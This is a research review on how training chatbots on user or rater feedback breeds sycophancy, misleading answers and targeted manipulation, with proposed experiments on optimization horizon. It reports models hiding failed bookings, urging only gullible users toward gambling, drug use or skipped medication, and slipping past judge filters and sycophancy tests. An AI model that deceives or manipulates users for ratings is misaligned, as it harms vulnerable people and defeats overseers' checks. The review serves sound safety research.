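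These preferences may only show that people like hearing their own views. Another experiment by Sharma and colleagues comes closer to measuring influence. They collected 266 common misconceptions and generated replies that either agreed convincingly or corrected the mistake and explained it. The people comparing these replies had not expressed the misconception themselves and couldn't look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the agreeable reply above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable reply scored higher 45% of the time.

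If a rater has no stake in a false belief and still prefers the reply defending it, they probably found that reply convincing. The reply influenced how the rater judged that one reply, but the experiment didn't test whether the influence lasted. The agreeable replies were the best of 4,096 attempts, so they show what a strong search can find rather than what assistants usually wrote.

Optimizing for the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies reduced two forms of it. Reinforcement learning increased two forms, including one that the first method had reduced. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so the earlier stages of training probably contributed too.

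### When evaluators can't check the answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. The models, each with about 7 billion parameters, either answered questions about long passages or wrote programs. Each episode contained one answer, so there was no later turn in which a model could be rewarded for its influence.

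For the questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes each to judge an answer and its supporting argument, with the passage in front of them. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for judging correctly and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF. The researchers used two reward models for the questions, one trained to imitate human judgments on this task and the other based on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests.

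| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF | Change in approval of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Correctness barely improved. The middle two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, to keep the comparison fair. The trained question-answering models invented more believable evidence and contradicted themselves less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests, which it had never seen. Evaluators made more mistakes than before, even though they put in about as much effort or slightly more.

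The experiment behind these apparently large effects of single-turn influence has serious problems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna and Lukas Fluri, advised by Micah Carroll, report that the reward models never saw the passages. The model in training saw only the beginning of each passage, which wasn't enough to determine the answer in roughly 86% to 88% of cases. In their replication, trained models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

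The critics then reran the setting that used the general reward model. They supplied the whole passage, used a newer model and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two settings. In the programming setting, they found that about 35% of problem descriptions were missing their endings, and that a limit on output length might have encouraged dense code. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, since real evaluators often can't check everything either.

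One explanation for most of these results is that if a model can't work out the right answer and the reward can't detect it, the model can learn little except how to sound right. If the right answer is available, giving it may be an easier way to score well. This explanation is incomplete, because when the critics cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and the reward hacking still didn't return.

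The original figures therefore show that single-turn training can make wrong answers more convincing under poor supervision, but not how often ordinary RLHF does so. The critics accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback. The best-known case is the overly flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in 2025. The experiment didn't measure whether evaluators' beliefs or wants had changed once they moved on to the next question.

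### Sycophancy and its effect on users since 2025

Sycophancy persisted after the models of 2023. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests from 2025 that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases involving medical or mathematical questions. In 14.7% of cases, a model abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one after the user disagreed. The second figure is a better measure of harm, because a model is sometimes right to change its answer. Both figures are at least a year old, so they are a poor guide to the chatbots of late 2026.

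*Sweet Talkers* (2026) describes research in which models gave way to users' objections more often when they were phrased as conversation than as an evaluation task. It also cites a 2026 finding that training models to be warm and empathetic makes them more sycophantic. A developer who rewards warmth for good reasons may therefore increase sycophancy too.

Experiments with users provide the most direct evidence that replies with more influence also get higher ratings. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI became less willing to repair the relationship than people who used a less agreeable one. They also rated its replies higher for quality, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. The sycophantic AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often,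 which may partly explain its influence.

The users whose judgment shifted also gave the ratings, so the single-turn incentive doesn't depend on an outside rater misreading the conversation. But the experiment measured intentions about one conflict. It didn't show that anyone had come to want different things from relationships in general, or that the change in judgment caused the higher ratings. Users may have liked the agreement for its own sake and shifted their judgment as a side effect.

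*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* also describes experiments in which agreeable models made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants afterwards considered themselves more intelligent and empathetic, and they rated the sycophantic replies as better. *SWAY* (2026) summarizes related work in which such replies increased people's confidence without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth. These changes in belief and self-image go further than a mistaken rating, but they aren't evidence of a lasting change in preferences.

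### How far one conversation can move someone

The largest measured effects come from systems instructed to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first two, AI systems raised agreement with a policy by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader.

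The median conversation had six turns. If each turn contributed equally, one reply would account for a little over 2 points, but the researchers didn't measure attitudes within conversations. Training on ratings might also produce much less influence than instructions to persuade.

Persuasion and approval also rose together in these experiments. When the researchers limited the AI to human-length messages at human speed, it became less persuasive and people rated it lower, by about 12 points for its arguments and for how much they had learned, and by about 6 points for their enjoyment. In this comparison, a system would have lost no approval by being more persuasive, and might have gained some.

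The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's feeling that the partner had lied or made things up. People's feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Training a system on these people's ratings would have done little to discourage false claims.

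In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children. Talking to an AI first raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. When people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable, although a small part of the effect on political attitudes lasted. Hackenburg and colleagues found changes in opinions and donations, but they did not measure whether people's tastes or standards had changed.

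### How small effects add up

A single-turn objective has no term for what a user will want after a hundred turns. What she wants can still change a lot over those turns, because the same kind of reply may score highest on every one.

Suppose a flattering reply gets the best immediate rating and also raises the user's expectation of praise by 0.1 points on some scale. After 100 such replies, her expectations have risen by 10 points. If each reply had instead raised or lowered them by 0.1 points at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and her expectations would typically have ended up about 1 point from where they began. Training on ratings can make the changes go in the same direction, even if it never takes their total into account.

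How far she moves also depends on how fast each push fades. If she keeps 95% of the accumulated change from one turn to the next, the total levels off at 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2 points. If she keeps 99%, it levels off at 10 points.

Confidence can build up in a similar way. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* models sycophancy as a sampling problem. In a hypothetical case, a user mistakes agreement for data. She starts out thinking a false idea is 60% likely (odds of 1.5 to 1) and treats each agreeing reply as independent evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.5. After five replies, she is 92% sure, though the chatbot has only repeated her own view. Each reply may have been the one she would have rated highest at the time.

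This kind of accumulation is more limited than what a long-horizon system could plan, because a myopic objective still filters out steps that lower approval at first. But if the accumulated change eventually makes the user unhappy, the objective doesn't penalize the earlier replies for it.

Retraining can increase the drift. If a developer collects new ratings from users who have come to expect more praise, the next reward model will learn their new standard. The next chatbot then starts from that standard, even though every training run had a horizon of one turn.

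No one yet knows how much of this happens in practice. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects of persuasion. Chatbot users also hear from friends, newspapers and other software, and some of those influences will counteract the chatbot's.

### Measuring the single-turn share

The simplest way to estimate how much of a rating comes from misleading the rater would be to collect two ratings. Researchers could ask people to rate a reply right after reading it, then show them a fact-check and anything important the reply left out, and ask them to rate it again. The average drop would indicate how much of the first rating came from misleading them. This method would miss flattery that still raised the second rating, and some people would stick to their first rating to seem consistent.

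To connect ratings with lasting change in users, researchers would have to train several copies of one model and follow their users for months. One copy would learn from immediate ratings of single turns, another from single-turn ratings given after a fact-check, and a third from ratings added up over whole conversations. A comparison group would use no chatbot. The researchers would measure people's opinions, what they wanted, and how they judged new replies. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) uses part of this design. It compares an ordinary assistant, an objective one, and two that are sycophantic to different degrees, and it measures users' ratings of the assistant separately from what they think or produce after using it.

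Suppose that, relative to the comparison group, users' preferences moved by 10 points with the whole-conversation copy, 7 points with the immediate-rating copy and 2 points with the fact-checked copy. The whole-conversation copy would then move preferences 8 points more than the fact-checked copy. Single-turn training on immediate ratings would still produce 5 of those points, so shortening the horizon would remove only 3. If the immediate-rating copy moved preferences by 3 points instead, shortening the horizon would remove 7 of the 8.

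## What language models learned from simulated user feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a chatbot learns when it is trained on ratings from the people it talks to. Companies have reasons to train chatbots this way, since users' ratings are free, reflect how satisfied customers are, and could help a chatbot adapt to each person. The researchers had language models play the users. An experiment that trained chatbots on real users' ratings and followed those users for months would be slow, and it could hurt people if the training went wrong.

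The researchers looked for "feedback gaming", or getting positive feedback in ways that don't serve the user. They avoided the older term "feedback tampering" because they thought it suited deeper and more lasting changes, such as to someone's values. Their study is mostly about how a chatbot behaves to get good ratings, and only partly about whether the chatbot changes what people want.

### How the training works

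Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. The training method was an iterated version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single replies labelled good or bad. Ordinary RLHF needs comparisons between replies to the same prompt, which users don't provide when they click a thumbs-up button.

Each round of training has five steps:

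1. The current chatbot holds thousands of conversations with simulated users. Each one starts from a different situation, taken from about 130,000 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote beforehand.
2. A second language model takes the user's point of view and rates each reply from 1 to 10. The score is an average weighted by how likely the model is to give each rating, so a model split evenly between 6 and 8 gives a 7.
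3. The researchers average the scores within each conversation. They label the best sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the worst sixteenth thumbs-down, and discard the rest.
4. KTO makes the replies in thumbs-up conversations more likely and those in thumbs-down conversations less likely.
5. The updated chatbot starts the next round.

The researchers repeated this until ratings stopped rising, then tested the highest-rated version, the one a company would probably release.

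The third step determines the horizon. Every reply in a well-rated conversation gets the same positive label, even one that the user disliked at the time. Suppose the replies in one two-turn conversation score 4 and 9, and those in another score 6 and 6. The first conversation has the higher average, 6.5 against 6. If only the first counts as well-rated, KTO reinforces its opening reply, which scored 4. The objective is therefore multi-turn when training uses two-turn conversations and myopic when it uses one-turn conversations.

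Under KTO, new behaviour comes only from random variation in the chatbot's replies. This might not have been enough, because the original model rarely behaved badly in most of the settings. In early experiments, a simpler method that trained only on the best conversations gave similar results, but more slowly and less reliably.

### Four kinds of conversation

At first, every simulated user was gameable, meaning that harmful replies could win positive feedback from them.

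| Setting | Turns | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | A user describes a problem such as gambling, drug use or anger | To encourage the harmful behaviour |
| Political questions | 1 | A user asks for an opinion in a way that reveals their own | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |
| Booking assistance | 2 | A user wants to book something, but the booking tool fails | To hide the failure or talk the user out of booking |
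| Action advice | 2 | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To play down the risks so that more users go ahead |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters also became more harmful, although the researchers had spent less effort tuning their training. GPT-4o-mini judged how harmful the conversations were in most settings, but in the action-advice setting the researchers counted how often the simulated user went ahead with the action.

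In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for more. The trained chatbot called this a temporary loan and advised her to monitor the inventory so that nobody would notice.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward such replies. In conversations about overspending, for example, they told the rating model that the user would like the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. The experiment shows that a safety-trained chatbot can quickly learn to give this kind of encouragement to people who reward it, but it can't show how often real people reward it.

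In political conversations, the chatbot was fairly sycophantic before training and became more so. When a user asked whether violence was sometimes necessary for change, the trained chatbot agreed and praised Stalin.

The booking tool always failed, and users couldn't see the error message. The rating model's instructions said that users don't like errors. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to question whether the user should book at all, or to ask for more details as if nothing had gone wrong. The chatbot's instructions said that users wouldn't know about an error unless it told them, which may have made the lie easier to learn. A real customer would discover the lie on arriving at the restaurant. The simulated conversation ended long before that, but a longer horizon might have captured this delayed harm.

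Action advice comes closest to influence that is rewarded later. After the chatbot's first reply, another model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead, and the simulation used that probability to decide at random whether they did. The user then reported back, and the chatbot replied again. Users who had gone ahead had enjoyed it, so they tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. In one example, a transplant patient wondered about skipping a dose of their anti-rejection drug. The chatbot said that missing one dose probably wouldn't matter, and the patient came back delighted at having skipped it. The researchers acknowledge that it is unrealistic for harmful choices to turn out so well so consistently.

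### Harming only the users who reward it

Many people who talk to a therapy chatbot would probably prefer honest advice, so the researchers also mixed gameable users with users who rewarded good advice. The chatbot saw notes about each user, as it might if it remembered earlier conversations. The notes suggested that gameable users were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot, and that the others were independent.

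Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. The researchers illustrated this with two versions of a man called Mateo, who had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. The chatbot offered to help the independent Mateo understand his anger, but told the gullible one that his staff were incompetent and his wife should be more submissive.

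Encouraging only the gameable users is the best policy under the objective. A chatbot that encouraged everyone would lose ratings from 98% of users, and one that encouraged nobody would miss the extra reward from the other 2%. The selection step may also have increased the gameable users' share of the thumbs-up examples. If all their conversations had landed in the best-rated sixteenth (6.25%), they would have made up 2/6.25, or 32%, of those examples.

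In a post about the work, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers report that the share of gameable users barely affected how much harm those users received. They suspect that the number of examples matters more than the percentage. If so, a company with millions of users might have enough examples to produce such harm even if a much smaller share of them were gameable.

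Calling a user gullible in the notes makes the task look easy. The researchers therefore tried four other versions, in which half the users were gameable:

- When the notes were gone but the user's message made the difference fairly clear, the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the notes.
- When the messages differed only subtly, it struggled to tell users apart in one turn but had no trouble with two.
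- When both kinds of user started with identical messages, it had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.
- When the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, it again learned faster than with the original notes.

The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. They also compare the result to a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour triggered by a particular cue. People usually plant backdoors on purpose, but ordinary training on feedback created this one.

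The 2% result is hard to combine with the follow-up results because the chatbot had the notes when 2% of users were gameable, while the versions without notes used 50%. Suppose that encouraging a gameable user gains as much reward as encouraging anyone else loses. In an evenly split population, encouragement raises expected reward as soon as the evidence favours the user being gameable. If only 2% of users are gameable, the evidence has to favour that conclusion by more than 49 to 1, so the chatbot might not encourage gameable users who are hard to identify. The researchers also expect the 75% and 20% figures to change with the share of gameable users. In the 2025 conference version of the paper, Williams and colleagues state the targeting claim more cautiously and add that the incentive depends partly on how easy gameable users are to identify.

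Paid raters are harder to target than users because the chatbot usually has no information about the person who will judge a reply. It can learn tricks that work on the average rater, but it can't use a trick only on one particular rater. Switching from paid raters to users can therefore create a new incentive to target individuals, even if the horizon stays at one turn.

### Safety data and a judge that filters conversations

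The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round, using two public datasets of human judgements about harmful and harmless replies, one from Anthropic and the other PKU-SafeRLHF. Harm fell slightly in some settings, but the chatbot still learned much of the harmful behaviour even when safety data made up 75% of the training mix.

They then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. In different versions, this judge followed a short instruction, applied a long list of principles, or scored harm on a five-point scale with a strict cutoff. Another version used the harmful conversations as thumbs-down examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of two of the more promising ones didn't add up when they were combined.

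In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, it learned to steer users away from booking. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival and had mentioned that reading subtitles might be tiring. After the tool failed, the chatbot agreed and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first, without mentioning the failure. The judge had access to the error message, and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception, but it still let many such conversations through.

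In the therapy and political settings, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot became harmful anyway. According to the researchers' post, the judge was rejecting almost every conversation by the end of one set of therapy runs. The researchers attribute the harmful behavior to the chatbot learning from small differences among the conversations that passed. For example, if the judge removes every reply that scores above 4 on a ten-point scale of harm, gameable users still prefer a 3 to a 1. Training then moves the chatbot towards 3, and it may continue to 6 or 8, even though no reply above 4 ever received a thumbs-up.

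If this explanation is right, removing every harmful example isn't enough. A developer would also have to make sure that slightly worse replies don't consistently earn higher ratings than slightly better ones, which is much harder to check. A judge model can also block replies while people are using the chatbot. That would have stopped most of the harm in therapy conversations, but not the steering in the booking setting, which the judge didn't detect.

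### Tests that missed the change

A developer might hope to catch a harmful chatbot with standard tests before releasing it. The researchers ran two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests, one on answers and one on feedback, and a test of toxic language. Williams and colleagues give these scores, where higher is worse:

| Version of the chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxic language |
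|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The tests gave some warning when every therapy user was gameable. Two of the three scores rose by half, which a careful developer might have noticed. But the chatbot that harmed only 2% of users scored slightly better than the original model on every test. The chatbot trained with safety data scored best of all, so a developer who relied on these scores would have concluded that the safety training had worked, although it had done little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations.

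These prompts contained no notes about gullible users, so nothing in them set off the targeted behaviour. The researchers guessed, in a discussion below their post, that adding such notes would raise the scores a lot. A developer could easily try this, but would have to know which cue to add, and the cue might be as arbitrary as a favourite colour. A judge reading conversations like those used in training can catch the obvious cases, but outsiders who test a model usually don't have those conversations.

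The harmful behaviour spread from the situations used in training to new topics in the same setting, and sometimes to other settings. A chatbot trained only on action advice, for instance, consistently lied about bookings. The low test scores therefore don't mean that the chatbots had merely memorized what to do in familiar conversations.

Reading the chatbot's reasoning was not a reliable safeguard either. The researchers asked a trained therapy chatbot to write out its reasons before replying, which it hadn't done during training. It usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine. The chatbot advised against it in only one of 20 attempts, and in another it reasoned that the doctors were wrong. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", but they don't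 claim that the written reasons reveal why the chatbot acted as it did. They also used an unusually forceful prompt to get detailed reasons, which may partly explain the wording.

### One, two and ten turns

The therapy and political results show that a horizon of one turn doesn't prevent severe harm. The conversation ended after the chatbot's reply, so none of the reward came from later turns.

These results are weaker evidence about influence. A simulated therapy user already wanted encouragement before reading the reply, and the rating model's instructions kept that wish fixed, so the reply could earn a high rating by satisfying it, without changing the user. A real person might change after getting that encouragement, but the simulation stopped too early to include this. The booking lies fit the definition of influence better, because the reply creates a false belief that leads the user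 to give a good rating.

Action advice is the only one of the four settings designed so that influencing the user in one turn raises the rating in the next. But the first reply also received its own rating. In the rating model's instructions, the user hates replies that refuse to engage, so an encouraging first reply may have scored well immediately. To separate the two effects, researchers could repeat the training while crediting the first reply only with its own rating. If the chatbot still learned to play down the risks, the second turn's rating wasn't necessary for the harm. The main results don't include this comparison.

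A second turn can also give the chatbot more information about the user. In the version with subtle differences between messages, the chatbot could identify gameable users much better after two turns than after one. A chatbot with a myopic objective could use that information too, since it sees the conversation so far when it writes each reply. So longer conversations could lead to more targeted harm without a longer optimization horizon.

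Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten turns in exploratory runs and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two turns. Training at these lengths was unstable, and they conclude that their method wasn't good enough at optimizing over many turns. It gives every reply in a ten-turn conversation the same label, regardless of which reply earned the good rating. They expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve, which is plausible, but they didn't find this. The study is therefore not evidence that longer interactions produce more influence, and it isn't good evidence that long horizons are safe either, because a method that fails to optimize over ten turns will also miss most strategies that need ten turns.

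### Feedback from real users, and later simulations

The researchers didn't train on real people, partly for ethical reasons. They cite Wen and colleagues' experiment as evidence that similar effects occur with human raters, but that experiment has the serious problems described earlier, and it used paid evaluators.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) tests part of the idea on a live chatbot. It trains a reward model to predict whether users will react positively to a reply, and combines this reward with others for helpfulness and safety. Positive feedback rose significantly in tests that compared versions of the chatbot. The paper concludes that developers can train on users' reactions while keeping a model safe and helpful, but it reports trade-offs in the model's behaviour and new ways to game the reward.

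This result is more hopeful than those from the simulations, and it comes from ordinary users, most of whom probably don't reward dangerous advice. But harm to 2% of users would be hard to see in an average over all of them. The researchers plan to add feedback from several turns and to optimize for retention, engagement and trust, which would lengthen the optimization horizon.

There are also reports of harm outside experiments. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful happened on some of the few platforms known to train on forms of user feedback. They think this training could have contributed. A handful of cases can't establish that, since the same platforms also offer companionship and may attract more vulnerable people. *Position* cites a widely reported case in which a speculative late-night chat came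 to dominate a user's life within days. The chatbot kept reinforcing a sense of progress and urgency while the user's sleep and eating deteriorated. A chatbot could do this without having been trained over a long horizon.

Later simulations have changed the source of the feedback. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, argue that misalignment can emerge when language models compete with each other for audiences. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) is about what may happen when people's politics affect which model they use. The political chatbot in the 2024 study learned to agree with each user separately, but if people choose models by their politics, each model could drift towards its own users' views without having to work out each user's politics.

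*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) removes the gameable users and repeatedly updates a model using feedback from a simulated user, played by a fixed copy of Qwen3 8B. In one setting, this user gives only short, friendly reactions to qualities like clarity and organization. In the other, it expresses harmless preferences about communication, such as wanting easy-to-follow explanations. It accepts refusals in both settings. As its title states, the paper claims that misalignment can still emerge from this kind of benign training. If that holds up, screening out users who reward harmful advice would not be enough to make repeated training on feedback safe.

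Other researchers are deliberately training for longer conversations. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) criticizes existing methods for favouring immediate reward over a conversation's long-term value. At every turn, its simulated user predicts its own likelihood of ending the conversation, and the chatbot's immediate reward depends on that prediction. In the 2024 study, a similar prediction only determined how long a conversation lasted. When the prediction is part of the reward, a reply that makes the user feel guilty about leaving could score well even if training counts only one turn.

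## What simulated users can and cannot show about horizon

The chatbots that learned to encourage gambling and hide failed bookings were trained on simulated users, partly because training them on real people could have done harm. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* for simulating studies that would expose people to hate speech or misinformation, and add that data from people is expensive.

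Simulators also allow measurements that nobody can make on a person. If the simulator stores a preference state θ, a researcher can read it at every turn instead of inferring it from ratings. She can also measure the chatbot's influence on a user by running that user twice from the same starting point, once with the chatbot and once without it, and comparing the two runs.

### An experiment that changes only the horizon

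To test whether a longer horizon makes a chatbot change people more, researchers could take one base model, one set of simulated users and one rule for turning a user's reaction into a reward, and train copies of the model at horizons of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 turns. Every conversation would have the same length, and the copies would differ only in how many ratings count toward each reply's reward. At a horizon of H, a reply at turn t gets credit for the ratings from turn t to turn t + H − 1. If training uses the first 20 replies, conversations have to run for 39 turns so that the twentieth reply can also get credit for 20 ratings.

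After training, each copy talks to new users while the researchers record θ. They then simulate the same users with no chatbot, as the inaction baseline. What inaction means for a chatbot is debatable, so they might add a second baseline in which the chatbot gives bland, neutral replies.

This comparison measures how much each chatbot changes people, but not why. A chatbot that recommends jazz to a jazz fan may deepen her taste for it even if training never rewarded the change. The researchers therefore train all five copies again with frozen preferences, restoring the user's original θ before each rating so that no reply can earn more reward by changing her. They then test these copies on users whose preferences can change. If a copy flatters people as much after frozen training, it could have learned to do so because users already liked flattery. If the flattery appears only after training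 on users whose preferences can change, that is evidence that it earned reward by changing them.

Here is what the results might look like, with made-up figures for how far users' preferences move beyond the inaction run:

| Training horizon | Trained on movable users | Trained on frozen users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
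| 20 | 13 | 5 | 8 |

The 4 or 5 points in the third column are a side effect of satisfying the preferences people already have. The 2-point difference at a horizon of one turn comes from influence that has its benefit within a single reply. Only the rise from 2 to 8 points depends on the horizon, and it suggests a break-even point between 11 and 20 turns.

θ includes beliefs as well as tastes, so the researchers have to decide what to freeze. If they freeze only tastes, the frozen run will still include any reward the chatbot earns by making users believe something false. Freezing tastes and beliefs in separate runs would show which of them the chatbot had learned to change.

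Simpler designs change other things along with the horizon. If conversations are only as long as the horizon, the 20-turn copy trains on 20 times as many replies per conversation as the one-turn copy and learns more about each user. If users can leave, those who stay for 20 turns are a different group from those who stay for two. Giving every copy conversations of equal length with users who can't leave avoids all three problems, and the researchers can let users leave in a later experiment.

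Even when conversations are the same length, the 20-turn copy learns from a noisier signal. If each rating has independent random error, the sum of 20 ratings has about 4.5 times as much error as a single rating, so the researchers need 20 times as many conversations to estimate a reply's effect equally well. A 20-turn copy that shows no extra influence may just have failed to learn, as Williams and colleagues suspected of their ten-turn runs. To check, the researchers could include a task with a harmless long-term strategy, such as asking a dull question early to get better answers 15 turns later. If the 20-turn copy doesn't learn to ask it, the lack of extra influence is only weak evidence that a longer horizon has no effect.

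### How closely simulators resemble people

Changing the simulator can change the results even when the chatbot stays the same. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept a customer-service agent based on GPT-5.5 fixed while seven language models took turns playing the customer in 375 tasks. The agent's average reward ranged from 64.4 to 79.6 out of 100. The simulators' most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it. One customer opened the conversation with a name and phone number that the agent was supposed to request. Oversharing barely affected the agent's success rate, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call and asked 0.26 fewer questions on average.

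This fault matters for a horizon experiment because asking a question is an honest way to give up reward now and gain it later. If users volunteer everything at the start, a long horizon offers fewer ways to gain reward without influencing them. They may also reveal immediately whether they can be gamed. Jain and Sandhu tested whether simulators followed their instructions, not whether they resembled people, and used a language model to grade them.

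*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) tries to make simulated customers more realistic. It uses an evolutionary search to find ways of generating customers who are, for example, terse, forgetful or suspicious. The search favours customers whose conversations resemble real ones on 19 measures of style and behaviour. Human judges took these simulated customers for people 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the default simulator. The paper then compares an agent trained partly on the new customers with one trained only on the default ones. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the first agent completed 36.4% of its tasks and the second 29.5%.

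These customers sound more human, but each one's goal stays fixed, and the researchers leave modelling internal states to future work. A realistic style could make it harder to notice that a simulated user's preferences behave unrealistically.

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trains simulators on human conversations, along with people's own reports of why they sent each message and how they felt about the replies. An agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real users, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when leading commercial models played the users. With the trained simulators, its success rate was within 10.3 points of the rate with real users. In tests with nine other simulated users and no real ones, agents trained against MIMESIS averaged 29.5, compared with 26.1 for agents trained against GPT-5.5.

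Phan and colleagues freeze their simulator while they train the agent, meaning that they stop updating its parameters. The simulated user's preferences can still change, because a model with fixed parameters can play someone who changes her mind.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, varied only the simulator used to train an assistant, then tested the resulting assistants with real people. Assistants trained against a model that had only been instructed to play a user didn't generalize to other simulators, and using a larger model as the simulator didn't help. A horizon effect that appears with only one simulator may therefore be a quirk of that simulator.

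A horizon experiment also needs a rating at every turn. Before writing the user's next message, the simulator in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) generates hidden thoughts about the last reply and a satisfaction score from 1 to 5. The researchers trained it on about 130,000 real conversations, but the thoughts and scores in the training data came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 909 other conversations that people had rated, the simulator's average scores correlated only 0.38 to 0.40 with the human ratings, depending on the model's size.

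Training on these scores still worked about as well as training on scores from a separate judge model, and took less than half the computing power. With either method, a small assistant went from meeting about 29% of the requirements in a set of test tasks to about 41%. But errors are harder to catch when one model supplies both the conversation and the reward, because if the simulated user is too easily flattered, the flaw affects both its next message and its score.

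None of these teams set out to model lasting changes in what a user wants. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) comes closest, with a recommender simulation in which users' profiles change as they reflect on their choices.

### Two opposite errors

A simulated user who changes too easily can create the incentive that an experiment is trying to detect. In the earlier five-turn example, influence is worthwhile only at horizons of 16 turns or more. If the simulated user gives in after two turns instead of five, influence becomes worthwhile at 7 turns. An experiment with horizons of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 turns would then find influence at 10 turns, even though influencing real people would not be worthwhile at that horizon.

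A chatbot may learn to exploit the existing tastes of a simulated user, but if those tastes are fixed, it gains nothing by trying to change them, however long its horizon. An experiment with such users therefore can't show that long horizons are safe.

There is evidence that language models change their minds too easily. Proma and colleagues gave 12 models the demographic details and personality scores of 341 people who had taken part in an earlier study. Like those people, the models rated a political statement, saw other people's ratings and could then revise their own. The models changed their ratings more than the people had, and 11 of the 12 moved more consistently towards the ratings they had seen. But the study measured conformity to a group after one exposure, so the result may not carry over to long conversations with a chatbot.

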